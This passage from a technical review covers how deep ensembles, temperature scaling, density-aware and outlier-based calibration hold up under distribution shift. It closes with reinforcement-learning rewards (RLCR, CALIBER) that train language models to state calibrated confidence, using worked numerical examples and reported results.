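The line may therefore reflect the tests as much as the models. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that most popular benchmarks don't include the harmful changes in spurious correlations that they are supposed to test for. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) did include such changes, planting misleading clues in text and reversing them at test time. Invariant risk minimisation scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ordinary training on familiar data, but 6.9 to 58.1 points higher on the reversed data.

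### Splitting an ensemble's uncertainty

The usual explanation for why ensembles should be more robust is that their members are diverse and tend to disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* by splitting an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts.

They measure the uncertainty of a prediction as

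U = 1 − Σ (probability of each label)²

U is zero if one label has all the probability, and it is highest if all labels are equally likely. For an ensemble,

ensemble uncertainty = average member uncertainty + diversity

where diversity is the variance of the members' probabilities, added up over the labels.

The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. It obeys a similar identity:

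average member score − ensemble score = diversity

Suppose two members examine a tumour patch and give the true label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5:

| | True label | Other label | Uncertainty U | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Member 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average of the members' values | – | – | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Ensemble | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

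Each member's probability for each label differs from the ensemble's by 0.2, so the diversity is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The ensemble is more uncertain than its average member by this amount (0.42 against 0.34), and its Brier score is better by the same amount (0.18 against 0.26).

The ensemble improves on its average member but not on member 1, which scores 0.02 alone. The gain also doesn't depend on which label is true. If the patch had the other label, the members would average 1.06 and the ensemble would score 0.98, still 0.08 better, but the ensemble's answer would be wrong.

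### Do ensembles rise above the line?

Abe and colleagues used 137 CIFAR-10 models from Miller and colleagues and 78 ImageNet models from Taori and colleagues. They also trained ten types of network on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, with five copies of each type that differed only in their random starting point and the order of the training images. They then combined the copies into ensembles. Their test data included newly gathered photos, photos from another collection and artificially corrupted photos.

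Diversity was higher on the shifted photos, as the usual explanation predicts. But when Abe and colleagues compared photos on which the members were equally uncertain, diversity was almost the same for familiar and shifted ones. The remaining differences were either a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant. Diversity rises under shift because each member becomes less certain, and uncertain members disagree more on any data.

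This weakens the case for treating disagreement as a separate measure of epistemic uncertainty. On the photos that Abe and colleagues tested, shift did not noticeably increase how often confident members contradicted each other, though one might expect a large increase at a new hospital. They also show that exact Bayesian inference does become more diverse on unfamiliar data in this kind of comparison, so they warn against treating the members of a deep ensemble as true samples from the posterior.

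Their other main finding is that ensembles lie on the same line as single models. The coefficients of the lines they fitted to each group differed by at most 1%. An ensemble was about as accurate under shift as a single network with the same in-distribution accuracy. The same was true of the Brier score, the log-likelihood and a squared measure of calibration error. Mixing different types of network did not help, nor did methods that use less compute by imitating an ensemble with one network.

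A single larger network can provide much the same benefit as an ensemble. An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and one wider network had nearly identical Brier scores, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on newly gathered photos. Both improved on a single ResNet-18 for mostly the same photos, with a correlation of 0.81 on familiar data and 0.76 on the new photos.

Ensembles are still more accurate and better calibrated than their own members, which is the comparison Seligmann and colleagues made. Abe and colleagues recommend them as a reliable way to improve a network, since training one large network to match an ensemble is not always easy. Abe and colleagues' evidence comes largely from shifts where in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance have a fairly linear relationship, so it is of little use for judging data such as the tumour patches, which show no such relationship.

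### Making members disagree on purpose

Different random seeds may not produce the variety that a majority vote needs. In *When are ensembles really effective?*, Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023) prove that, under a mild condition, the share of errors that voting removes is at most the rate at which two members disagree divided by their average error rate. If members are wrong on 20% of patches and disagree on 10%, voting can remove at most half of the errors. If a shift raises the error rate to 40% but the disagreement rate only to 15%, voting can remove at most 37.5%.

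For two-label problems, voting is guaranteed to reduce error when members disagree more often than they err. The fraction of the members' average error it removes is at least the ratio of their disagreement rate to their average error rate, minus 1. In experiments by Theisen and colleagues, ensembles of networks large enough to fit the training data perfectly usually had ratios below 1 and gained less than ensembles of decision trees. They also cite a finding that encouraging networks to disagree during training brings no significant benefit.

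Teney and colleagues used forced diversity for a different purpose. They trained 24 linear classifiers at once on the features of a frozen network, with the loss

classification loss + λ × Σ (gradient of classifier i · gradient of classifier j)

The sum runs over all pairs of classifiers and all training images, and each gradient shows which features most affect a classifier's answer. A pair adds 1 to the sum if both classifiers rely only on the same feature, with gradients (1, 0) and (1, 0), and adds nothing if they rely on different features, with gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1).

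On the tumour patches, this produced some classifiers that were more accurate at the new hospital than any from ordinary training, but less accurate at the familiar hospitals. The benefit came from individual classifiers, not from averaging them. Teney and colleagues say that no reliable method exists for finding these better classifiers, and choosing by in-distribution accuracy would reject them.

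### Calibrating two different models before averaging them

*Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (Kumar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) builds a two-member ensemble from a standard model, which is usually more accurate on familiar data, and a robust model, which is usually more accurate under shift.

Some of the robust models leave out inputs that the developers consider unreliable, such as the climate of the location shown in a satellite image. Others retrain only the last layer of a pretrained network. For ImageNet, the robust model is CLIP without fine-tuning.

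Kumar and colleagues choose a temperature for each model that makes its average confidence equal its accuracy on in-distribution validation data. They then average the two models' probabilities. The method needs no labelled or unlabelled data from the new domain. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over eleven natural shifts, such as new regions, new species of the same animal or photos instead of sketches.

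| Model | In-distribution | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7 | 65.2 |
| Robust | 86.8 | 72.3 |
| Calibrated ensemble | 90.3 | 74.5 |

The ensemble had the best average on both kinds of data. On ten of the eleven shifts, it matched or beat the better of its two members.

Temperature scaling never changes a single model's prediction, but it can change the prediction of an ensemble that averages its members' probabilities. Suppose there are only two labels, and the standard model gives label A a probability of 0.99 while the robust model gives label B a probability of 0.70. The average for A is (0.99 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.645, so the ensemble predicts A. If calibration lowers the standard model's 0.99 to 0.60, that model still predicts A, but the average for A falls to (0.60 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.45, and the ensemble predicts B.

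Bayes' theorem supports this choice if both models are calibrated, the labels are equally common and the models' outputs are independent given the true label. One model's probability of 0.60 for A is odds of 1.5 to 1, and the other's 0.70 for B is odds of 2.33 to 1. The combined odds are 2.33 / 1.5 = 1.56 to 1 for B, or a probability of 61%. Kumar and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, no other way of combining the two outputs makes fewer errors on in-distribution data. In practice, they average probabilities instead of multiplying odds because averaging was slightly more reliable under shift.

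### Comparable confidence matters more than correct confidence

The proof assumes calibrated models, but these models were badly calibrated under shift. After calibration on in-distribution data, the standard models had an average ECE of 1.6 points on that data and 11.3 on OOD data. The robust models averaged 2.3 and 6.8 points, respectively.

The ensemble can still work without calibrated members, because with two members and two labels it always gives the more confident member's answer. Suppose the shift makes both models overconfident by doubling their scores in the example. The standard model then gives A a probability of 0.69, and the robust model gives B a probability of 0.84. The ensemble still answers B, even though both confidences are too high.

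Under shift, the robust model usually had higher average confidence than the standard one. In DomainNet, where the models train on sketches and are tested on photos, average confidence was 93% for the robust model and 69% for the standard one.

Landcover, a satellite dataset with test data from Africa, is an exception. The robust model was about 5 points more accurate than the standard one but 6 points less confident, yet the ensemble still scored 60.8%, compared with 60.4% for the robust model and 55.7% for the standard one. So comparable average confidence is not strictly necessary for an ensemble to outperform both members, presumably because the ensemble depends on the two models' confidence on each image rather than on their averages.

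This may also explain why calibrating the members of an ordinary deep ensemble barely improves accuracy. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work that found no benefit when members differ mainly in their random seeds. Such members are probably about equally overconfident, so calibration changes them all in much the same way.

### How much does calibration contribute?

Kumar and colleagues also averaged the same models without calibrating them. Besides the natural shifts, they used three datasets in which a spurious correlation reverses: Waterbirds, MultiNLI and CivilComments. The next table gives OOD accuracy in per cent, measured on the worst group for these three datasets. Some averages were calculated from the results for individual datasets.

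| Shifts | Standard | Robust | Ensemble, uncalibrated | Ensemble, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven natural | 65.2 | 72.3 | 73.4 | 74.5 |
| Three reversed | 60.9 | 83.2 | 71.8 | about 75 |
| All fourteen | 64.3 | 74.6 | 73.1 | 74.7 |

On the natural shifts, calibration adds about 1.1 points of accuracy on average. More than half of that gain comes from DomainNet, where accuracy rises from 78.7% to 86.1%. Both DomainNet models were poorly calibrated on familiar data beforehand, with ECEs of 8.5 and 5.8 points. On the other ten shifts, calibration adds about 0.4 points on average. This comparison is still the most direct evidence that calibration can produce more correct answers on unseen data, because the calibrated and uncalibrated ensembles contain the same models and differ only in their temperatures.

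Much of the ensemble's OOD accuracy comes from the robust member. On six of the datasets, Kumar and colleagues compared their mixed ensemble with calibrated ensembles of two standard or two robust models. The mixed ensemble scored 76.5% on OOD data, two robust models 76.2% and two standard models 68.8%. The mixed ensemble's main advantage over two robust models was on familiar data, where it scored 91.8% compared with their 89.7%.

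These results are compatible with those of Abe and colleagues, who combined only models from standard training, including models of different types, and found no ensemble above the line. Kumar and colleagues instead combined a standard model with one that already had lower in-distribution accuracy but higher OOD accuracy.

Using the validation data to choose the members' weights, instead of their temperatures, gave 72.1% accuracy on OOD data over all fourteen datasets, compared with 74.7% for the calibrated ensemble. The weights that work best on familiar data favour the standard model. On ImageNet-R, which contains artworks and other renditions of objects, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 64.0%.

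Choosing the mixing weights is also difficult in weight averaging, which combines two networks' parameters instead of their outputs. In 2021, Wortsman and colleagues proposed averaging CLIP's parameters from before and after fine-tuning. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than either original, but the two must have the same architecture. Kumar and colleagues point out that finding the right mixture may require OOD data. Weight averaging doesn't use the networks' confidence, and in experiments by Oh and colleagues it gave the highest OOD accuracy while worsening calibration on ImageNet. Calibration is therefore only one way to combine a standard and a robust model.

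### When the spurious feature reverses

On the three datasets with reversed correlations, the calibrated ensemble was much better than the standard model but about 8 points worse than the robust one. Kumar and colleagues predicted this, proving that when the standard model's signal points to the wrong label under shift, the ensemble's accuracy lies between those of its members.

An ensemble can fail badly on the two-bit version of ColoredMNIST. On pooled training data, a colour classifier is calibrated with 85% confidence and a shape classifier with 75%. The colour classifier is more confident whenever the two disagree, so the ensemble always makes the same prediction as the colour classifier. At test time, the colour classifier is right 10% of the time, and so is the ensemble. Calibration on the training data causes this failure, because colour predicted the label better than shape did there.

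The ensemble does better if the spurious feature disappears. If the test digits were grey, the colour classifier would ideally give both labels a probability of 50%, so the ensemble would use shape and be right 75% of the time. Kumar and colleagues prove that the ensemble is at least as accurate as either member in cases like this, where the standard model gives the labels equal probability. But if the test digits had random colours, the colour classifier would still be 85% confident, so the ensemble would use colour and be right only half the time.

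## Do confidence estimates stay calibrated under shift?

Uncertainty estimates that are calibrated on familiar data can help on unseen data only if they stay calibrated there, and the colour classifier shows that they may not.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large test of calibration under shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained networks on clean photos, then tested them on photos with 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities. They also simulated shift in a Criteo dataset for predicting clicks on adverts by replacing some entries with random ones. The table gives ECE in percentage points.

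| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Adverts, median | Adverts, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 | 9.7 | 13.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 | 11.3 | 14.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 | 8.5 | 11.6 |
| Deep ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 14.1 |

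Dropout here means switching off random parts of one network and averaging the resulting predictions. Every method's calibration got worse as the shift grew. Temperature scaling worked well on clean photos and under mild shift, but did much worse than the ensembles under heavy shift. On the adverts, it was worse than no calibration.

Ensembles needed only five members to get most of their benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve calibration under medium or heavy shift, so Ovadia and colleagues concluded that size alone does not explain the ensembles' advantage. Abe and colleagues later found a wider network that matched an ensemble of four, so whether a larger network can match an ensemble may depend on the network and the shift.

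### Why a fitted temperature goes wrong

Suppose a tumour classifier with two labels always gives its chosen label a score 4 higher than the other. Its confidence is then 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴) = 98%. At the old hospital it is right 90% of the time, so the developer fits a temperature of 1.82, which lowers its confidence to 90%. At a new hospital it gives the same scores, so its confidence is still 90%, but it is right only 70% of the time. Lowering its confidence to 70% would require a temperature of 4.72.

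A network can also start out underconfident. The table compares the two cases.

| Score difference | Fitted temperature | Confidence before scaling | Confidence after scaling | Accuracy, old hospital | Accuracy, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.82 | 98% | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 0.68 | 82% | 90% | 90% | 70% |

For the overconfident network, scaling reduces the error in confidence at the new hospital from 28 points to 20. For the underconfident one, it increases the error from 12 points to 20, because it removes underconfidence that would have partly offset the overconfidence at the new hospital. This may be what happened with the adverts.

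The old temperature would still be right if the differences between the network's scores shrank enough to match its lower accuracy. For example, at a temperature of 1.82, a score difference of 1.54 gives 70% confidence, which would be calibrated if accuracy were also 70%. Score differences often do shrink on unfamiliar images, but usually not enough.

In two recent studies, models remained poorly calibrated under shift after temperature scaling. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tests classifiers on new subtypes of familiar classes, as if a dog classifier were shown new breeds. Temperature scaling lowered ECE on the new subtypes from 21.7 to 17.8 points on one dataset and from 19.3 to 8.3 on another. ECE on familiar subtypes was 1.4 points for both datasets. For satellite images with added cloud, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a case where a temperature fitted on clear images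 barely changed ECE, from 40.0 to 40.3 points.

### A different temperature for each input

If hospitals need different temperatures, one remedy is to predict the right temperature from the image. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) do this in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*. They first fit a separate temperature on labelled data from each known domain. They then fit a linear regression that predicts an image's domain temperature from the network's internal features. The regression can then predict a temperature for a new image without needing a domain label.

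If the two hospitals in the example are both known, with temperatures of 1.82 and 4.72, a patch from a third hospital whose features lie halfway between theirs gets a temperature of 3.27. A score difference of 4 then gives 77% confidence.

With ResNet-50 networks, the method reduced average ECE on unseen domains in RxRx1, the cell images from different experimental batches, to 5.25 points, compared with 13.78 for a single temperature. The gains were smaller on corrupted ImageNet photos (5.70 to 4.55) and on photos of landmarks (10.75 to 9.76). More flexible regressions did no better than the linear one. The method needs labelled data from several domains, and Yu and colleagues expect it to work when the new domain resembles one or more of them. The regression has little basis for predicting a high temperature if none of the hospitals with labelled data needed one.

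An alternative is to simulate the missing domains. In *Post Hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2021) do this by altering the validation images before fitting the calibration. This works only to the extent that the alterations resemble the real shift.

Density-aware calibration (DAC) avoids having to guess the shift. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), who propose it in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, reason that a network deserves less trust on inputs far from its training data. For each chosen layer l of the network, they measure the distance sₗ from the new input's features to those of its k-th nearest training example, where k is 50 for CIFAR-10. They then divide the scores by

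S(x) = w₀ + Σ wₗ × sₗ(x)

The method fits its weights on familiar validation data and keeps the distance weights positive, so a larger distance always lowers confidence. Suppose there is one layer, with w₀ = 1 and a distance weight of 2. A familiar patch at a distance of 0.4 gets S = 1.8, so a score difference of 4 gives 90% confidence. A strangely stained patch at a distance of 1.2 gets S = 3.4, and the same score difference gives 76% confidence.

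DAC is meant to be combined with another calibration method. The table shows ECE averaged over clean and corrupted photos, in percentage points. The last two networks were pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet.

| Training data and network | No calibration | Temperature scaling | Temperature scaling with DAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 19.27 | 4.96 | 4.49 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 34.41 | 11.54 | 6.49 |
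| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 10.50 | 4.47 | 3.48 |
| ImageNet, BiT-M | 11.71 | 7.17 | 4.40 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 3.78 | 4.23 | 3.80 |

Adding DAC lowered this average in 59 of 60 comparisons across 12 networks and five calibration methods. DAC put most of its weight on a few inner layers and never on the final scores, which are all that ordinary temperature scaling uses. But the weights come entirely from familiar data, so the method assumes that distance and error are related in much the same way farther from that data. The tests also relied on artificial corruptions.

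A newer method sets the temperature by how an input's confidence ranks against that of other inputs. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) argues that ranks are more stable than raw confidence when a shift rescales all the scores. But ranks alone can't be used to detect an equal fall in accuracy across all inputs.

### Calibrating with irrelevant pictures

A simpler repair is to include images unrelated to the task in the calibration data. Roschewitz and colleagues use photos of textures, such as fabric or bark, label each one with equal probabilities for all the classes, and fit the temperature as usual. If the network is confident about the textures, the fitted temperature rises.

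If the model correctly classifies 90 of the 100 tumour patches in the calibration data, the fitted confidence is 90%. Adding ten textures with the same score difference, each labelled as half tumour and half healthy, lowers it to (90 + 5) / 110 = 86%. This reduces the model's overconfidence at the new hospital from 20 points to 16, but makes it underconfident by 4 points at the old hospital, where it was perfectly calibrated. Confidence falls at both hospitals because the model uses the same temperature for both.

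Energy-based calibration, which Kim and Kwon proposed in 2024, also uses such outliers but gives each input its own temperature. It computes the input's energy, −log Σ exp(score), and compares it with the typical energies of two groups from the calibration stage. The first group contains inputs the model classified correctly, and the second contains those it misclassified, along with the outliers. The temperature rises if the energy is more typical of the second group. The method had the best results on corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photos, but the methods it was compared with had no access to the outliers.

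### Eight tasks with natural shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues tested temperature scaling, energy-based calibration and DAC, among other methods, on natural shifts. They trained 420 networks for eight tasks:

- two tasks of recognising ordinary objects when the subtypes change
- identifying wild animals at new camera locations
- recognising objects in drawings and paintings after training on photos
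- detecting tumour in tissue from new hospitals
- detecting disease in chest X-rays from another hospital
- grading eye disease in images from other countries and equipment
- rating breast density in mammograms from other scanners

One study combined five training losses with ten methods of calibrating the model after training. Exposure to texture photos as outliers gave the best calibration under shift on every task, as measured by both expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score, even for medical images, which look nothing like textures. Using outliers equal to about 10% of the calibration set usually gave a good balance between calibration on familiar data and on shifted data.

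When all the methods had access to outliers, the differences between them were not statistically significant. Plain temperature scaling with outliers did at least as well as energy-based calibration, so the outliers probably accounted for most of the earlier success of energy-based calibration. DAC helped a lot on the mammograms, changed little on the chest X-rays or either of the subtype tasks, and made some methods worse on the tumour patches.

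On five of the eight tasks, the methods with lower ECE on shifted data tended to have higher ECE on familiar data, as in the textures example. A hospital whose patients mostly resemble the training data might reasonably prefer a method that is better calibrated on familiar data.

Developers who want to skip calibration after training can use a loss that discourages confident predictions, either through label smoothing or through entropy regularisation, which penalises them directly. Among networks trained from scratch without later calibration, those that used both techniques had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On the two subtype tasks, their ECE was half that of ordinary training. Neither technique was as reliable alone. The choice of loss hardly matters once developers calibrate after training.

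Networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models such as CLIP and DINOv2 were much better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, whatever the calibration method. Calibrating with outliers still helped the fine-tuned networks. Temperature scaling with textures as the outliers gave them the best average calibration across familiar and shifted data on six of the eight tasks.

### Before or after ensembling?

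Ensembles of three networks were better calibrated than their members, and ensembles of fine-tuned networks had the best results overall. Roschewitz and colleagues got lower ECE under shift when they applied temperature scaling to each member before averaging than when they applied it to the averaged prediction. On familiar data, scaling the averaged prediction gave lower ECE for five of the tasks.

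This is probably because averaging lowers confidence. Suppose each member has 90% confidence and 90% accuracy at the old hospital. Because the members sometimes disagree, their averaged prediction might have only 87% confidence but 92% accuracy. Calibrating the averaged prediction raises its confidence to 92%, which is correct at the old hospital but removes the five-point underconfidence that would have been useful at a new one.

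Adding textures as outliers during calibration often worsened the calibration of ensembles, even under shift. Members calibrated this way are already less confident, and averaging their predictions may push confidence too low. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore recommend calibrating single networks with outliers and ensemble members with ordinary temperature scaling.

### A hundred pretrained models

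The choice of pretrained model affects accuracy as well as calibration. For *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection*, Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 100 pretrained models with between 3 million and 600 million parameters. Most had been pretrained on between 1.4 million and 14 million images. The main comparison left out models pretrained on billions of web images, which might have included pictures like those in the tests.

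The next table gives accuracy in per cent on an unseen domain. The first two results columns are for ResNet-50, with ordinary training (ERM) and with the best domain generalisation algorithm in DomainBed. The last is for a large vision transformer with ordinary training.

| Dataset | ResNet-50, ERM | ResNet-50, best algorithm | Large pretrained model, ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 88.1 | 89.1 | 96.7 |
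| Office-Home | 62.7 | 64.7 | 87.4 |
| DomainNet | 58.4 | 59.5 | 77.8 |
| VLCS | 76.4 | 77.5 | 82.2 |

Changing the model added 6 to 25 points, while changing the algorithm added at most 2. Both the error rate and expected calibration error (ECE) on unseen domains fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. More pretraining data also improved both. Some large models, such as the older VGG networks, did not fit the trend. EfficientNets, whose designers had used an automated search to maximise accuracy on ImageNet, did worse on unseen domains than expected from their ImageNet scores.

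Making a network larger is probably not enough to keep it calibrated under shift. Roschewitz and colleagues found that larger networks tended to be worse calibrated when trained from scratch, while a pretrained transformer was better calibrated than one of the same size without pretraining. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) had earlier found that larger models were better calibrated under shift, though slightly worse on in-distribution data.

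### One cause, two improvements

Naganuma and colleagues suggest that large pretrained models generalise better partly because they are less overconfident. They cite Wald and colleagues' result that calibration in several domains corresponds to using stable features. But that result concerns calibration in every training domain at once, whereas Naganuma and colleagues measured expected calibration error on one unseen domain.

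Accuracy and calibration may be correlated across models because pretraining on varied images improves both, even if neither affects the other. If so, a developer who improves calibration by some other means, such as temperature scaling, shouldn't expect accuracy to improve too.

Higher accuracy can also improve calibration directly. Suppose two networks both average 95% confidence at a new hospital, but one is right 70% of the time and the other 85%. Their ECEs are at least 25 and 10 percentage points, respectively. The more accurate network can have the lower ECE simply because its accuracy is closer to 95%, even though both networks are equally confident on average.

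One way to test for a causal link between calibration and accuracy is to change something that affects calibration and see whether accuracy changes too. Naganuma and colleagues in effect did this by varying weight decay, the penalty on large weights. A stronger penalty improved calibration on PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet but lowered accuracy on the unseen domain. Both improved only on VLCS, whose domains are all collections of photos. Networks can also keep more of their accuracy under shift without staying calibrated. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023), newer networks for labelling street scenes kept far more of their accuracy under shift than older ones, but ECE rose sharply for all of them.

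In Liu's experiments, ECE in the training domains predicted accuracy on unseen ones. This result is less open to the objection because the networks differed only in their random starting points, so model size and pretraining cannot explain the correlation. Reliance on spurious features still could, by harming both calibration and accuracy. A correlation is enough for choosing among finished models, but adding a calibration penalty to training relies on better calibration improving accuracy. Kumar and colleagues' comparison of ensembles is better evidence of a causal effect because only the temperatures differed, but the average gain was about one point.

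### Calibrated uncertainty as a guide to new data

Uncertainty could also improve accuracy by showing which new data to collect. In active learning, a model picks the cases it is most uncertain about, researchers supply the correct answers, and the model trains again with those cases added. *When Active Learning Fails* (Dale, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether calibration helps with this.

Researchers trained models to predict the formation energy of chemical compounds, leaving every compound that contained fluorine out of the training data. A graph neural network's average error was 0.036 electronvolts per atom on familiar compounds and 1.091 on those with fluorine, about 30 times higher. When they left out compounds containing iron instead, the error rose only from 0.037 to 0.064.

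The models' error bars came from the spread of predictions in an ensemble. Dale and colleagues calibrated them on familiar compounds, using either a linear adjustment or a small neural network, but this often made them less accurate on unfamiliar compounds. For example, if the error bars are twice as wide as they should be on familiar compounds, calibration halves them. On fluorine compounds, where the error bars may already be far too narrow, halving them makes them even less accurate. However, in some tests on another property, the band gap, the linear adjustment failed on familiar compounds but improved the error bars on unfamiliar ones.

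They then used the models' uncertainty estimates to choose which of the missing compounds to train on. The linear adjustment made almost no difference, as expected, because it keeps the compounds in the same order of uncertainty. The neural network can change the order but did not reliably help either. For formation energy, choosing fluorine compounds at random worked as well as or better than choosing the most uncertain ones until the models had been trained on about 20% of the available compounds. With iron, some uncertainty estimates did slightly better than random choice, though within the margin of error. For the band gap of fluorine compounds, no estimate beat random choice, with or without calibration.

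## Does training language models to state their confidence help on unfamiliar tasks?

A language model usually writes free text, unlike the classifiers in the earlier sections, so its developers first have to decide what counts as its confidence.

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and compute a probability for every possible next token. The simplest measure of confidence is the average probability of the tokens in the answer, but it works poorly for models that reason in text before answering. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), such a model usually commits to an answer during its reasoning, so it gives the answer's tokens high probabilities even when the answer is wrong.

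Another approach is to sample several answers and count how many agree. If seven of ten samples give the same answer, that answer gets a confidence of 70%. Sampling ten answers takes ten times the computing of sampling one, and a model can repeat the same mistake, so a wrong answer can also get high confidence.

The third option is to ask the model to give its confidence as a number. This works even when users can see only the model's text, but the numbers tend to be too high. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, gave maths problems to three small open models. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 50%, and wrong answers clustered at the same high values as right ones.

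### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers often train models to reason by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many questions, and training makes the attempts that earn a high reward more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR ("reinforcement learning with calibration rewards"), adds a penalty for misplaced confidence:

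reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. The table shows the results for two confidence levels.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward if right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |

A model that is right 60% of the time gets a higher average reward by stating 0.6 than 0.9. If an answer has probability p of being right, stating a confidence of p maximises the average reward, which is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

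The balance between the two terms matters. Without the first term, an answer with probability p of being correct earns an average reward of at most −p(1 − p), and a model can raise this to zero by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a small model without the first term, and its accuracy fell to almost zero.

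Doubling the penalty changes the average reward to 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below 0.5, so the model earns more reward by answering hard questions incorrectly. Tan and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs. Compared with rewarding correctness alone, the doubled penalty cut accuracy from 21.0% to 9.6% on the hardest questions and from 62.7% to 53.0% on the easiest.

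### From one kind of question to another

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on either HotpotQA or maths problems, then tested it on other question sets. The table shows average accuracy (per cent) and ECE (percentage points) on those sets.

| Training data | Reward | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | No training | 53.3 | 40 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 53.9 | 46 |
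| HotpotQA | RLCR | 56.2 | 21 |
| Maths | No training | 47.8 | 45 |
| Maths | Correctness only | 52.5 | 49 |
| Maths | RLCR | 50.9 | 25 |
| Maths | RLCR after a warm-up | 43.8 | 18 |

RLCR roughly halved ECE in both cases. Compared with the correctness reward, it raised accuracy by 2.3 points after training on HotpotQA but lowered it by 1.6 points after training on maths. The best-calibrated model, which was first trained to imitate 500 written analyses of uncertainty, was also the least accurate. Damani and colleagues suspect that this imitation training made it forget other things.

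Stated confidence can also improve accuracy when a model answers the same question several times. Suppose it gives answer A once, with 90% confidence, and answer B twice, with 40% and 30% confidence. A majority vote selects B, but weighting the votes by confidence selects A, by 0.9 to 0.7. Damani and colleagues found that weighted voting was more accurate than majority voting on average. As with the calibrated ensembles of Kumar and colleagues, the gain comes from how the answers are combined.

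In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) propose a method of the same name that asks a model for its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates its chance of solving the question, and after answering, it estimates the chance that its answer is right. If five of eight attempts at a question succeed, the target for the first estimate is 0.625 in all eight attempts. The target for the second is 1 in the five successful attempts and 0 in the other three.

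Finlay and colleagues trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on maths problems. They then tested the second estimate on GPQA (graduate-level science), TriviaQA (general trivia) and SimpleQA (obscure facts). The table compares CALIBER with training for correctness alone.

| Model and test | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, CALIBER | ECE, correctness only | ECE, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
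| 7B, GPQA | 38.6 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 9.3 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 64.5 | 63.0 | 31.7 | 8.2 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 4.9 | 5.0 | 78.9 | 29.6 |
| 30B, GPQA | 59.9 | 58.0 | 40.0 | 2.5 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 57.4 | 57.0 | 41.8 | 11.1 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 5.1 | 4.9 | 94.2 | 39.9 |

Calibration improved greatly in all six comparisons, while accuracy fell slightly in five. The 30B model became 1 to 4 points more accurate than it was before reinforcement learning, but the model trained for correctness alone also improved.

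Low ECE doesn't guarantee useful confidence here either. A common check is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. On GPQA, the 7B model trained with CALIBER had an AUROC of only 0.585, so its confidence was little help in deciding which answers to trust. On TriviaQA, the 30B model reached 0.857.

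Wang and colleagues compared RLCR and four other calibration rewards under the same conditions, training on maths and testing on eight other question sets. All five had accuracies between 43.4% and 44.0%, compared with 43.9% for the correctness reward and 45.4% before training. ECE was 51.5 points for the correctness reward and between 24.0 and 48.0 for the five calibration rewards.

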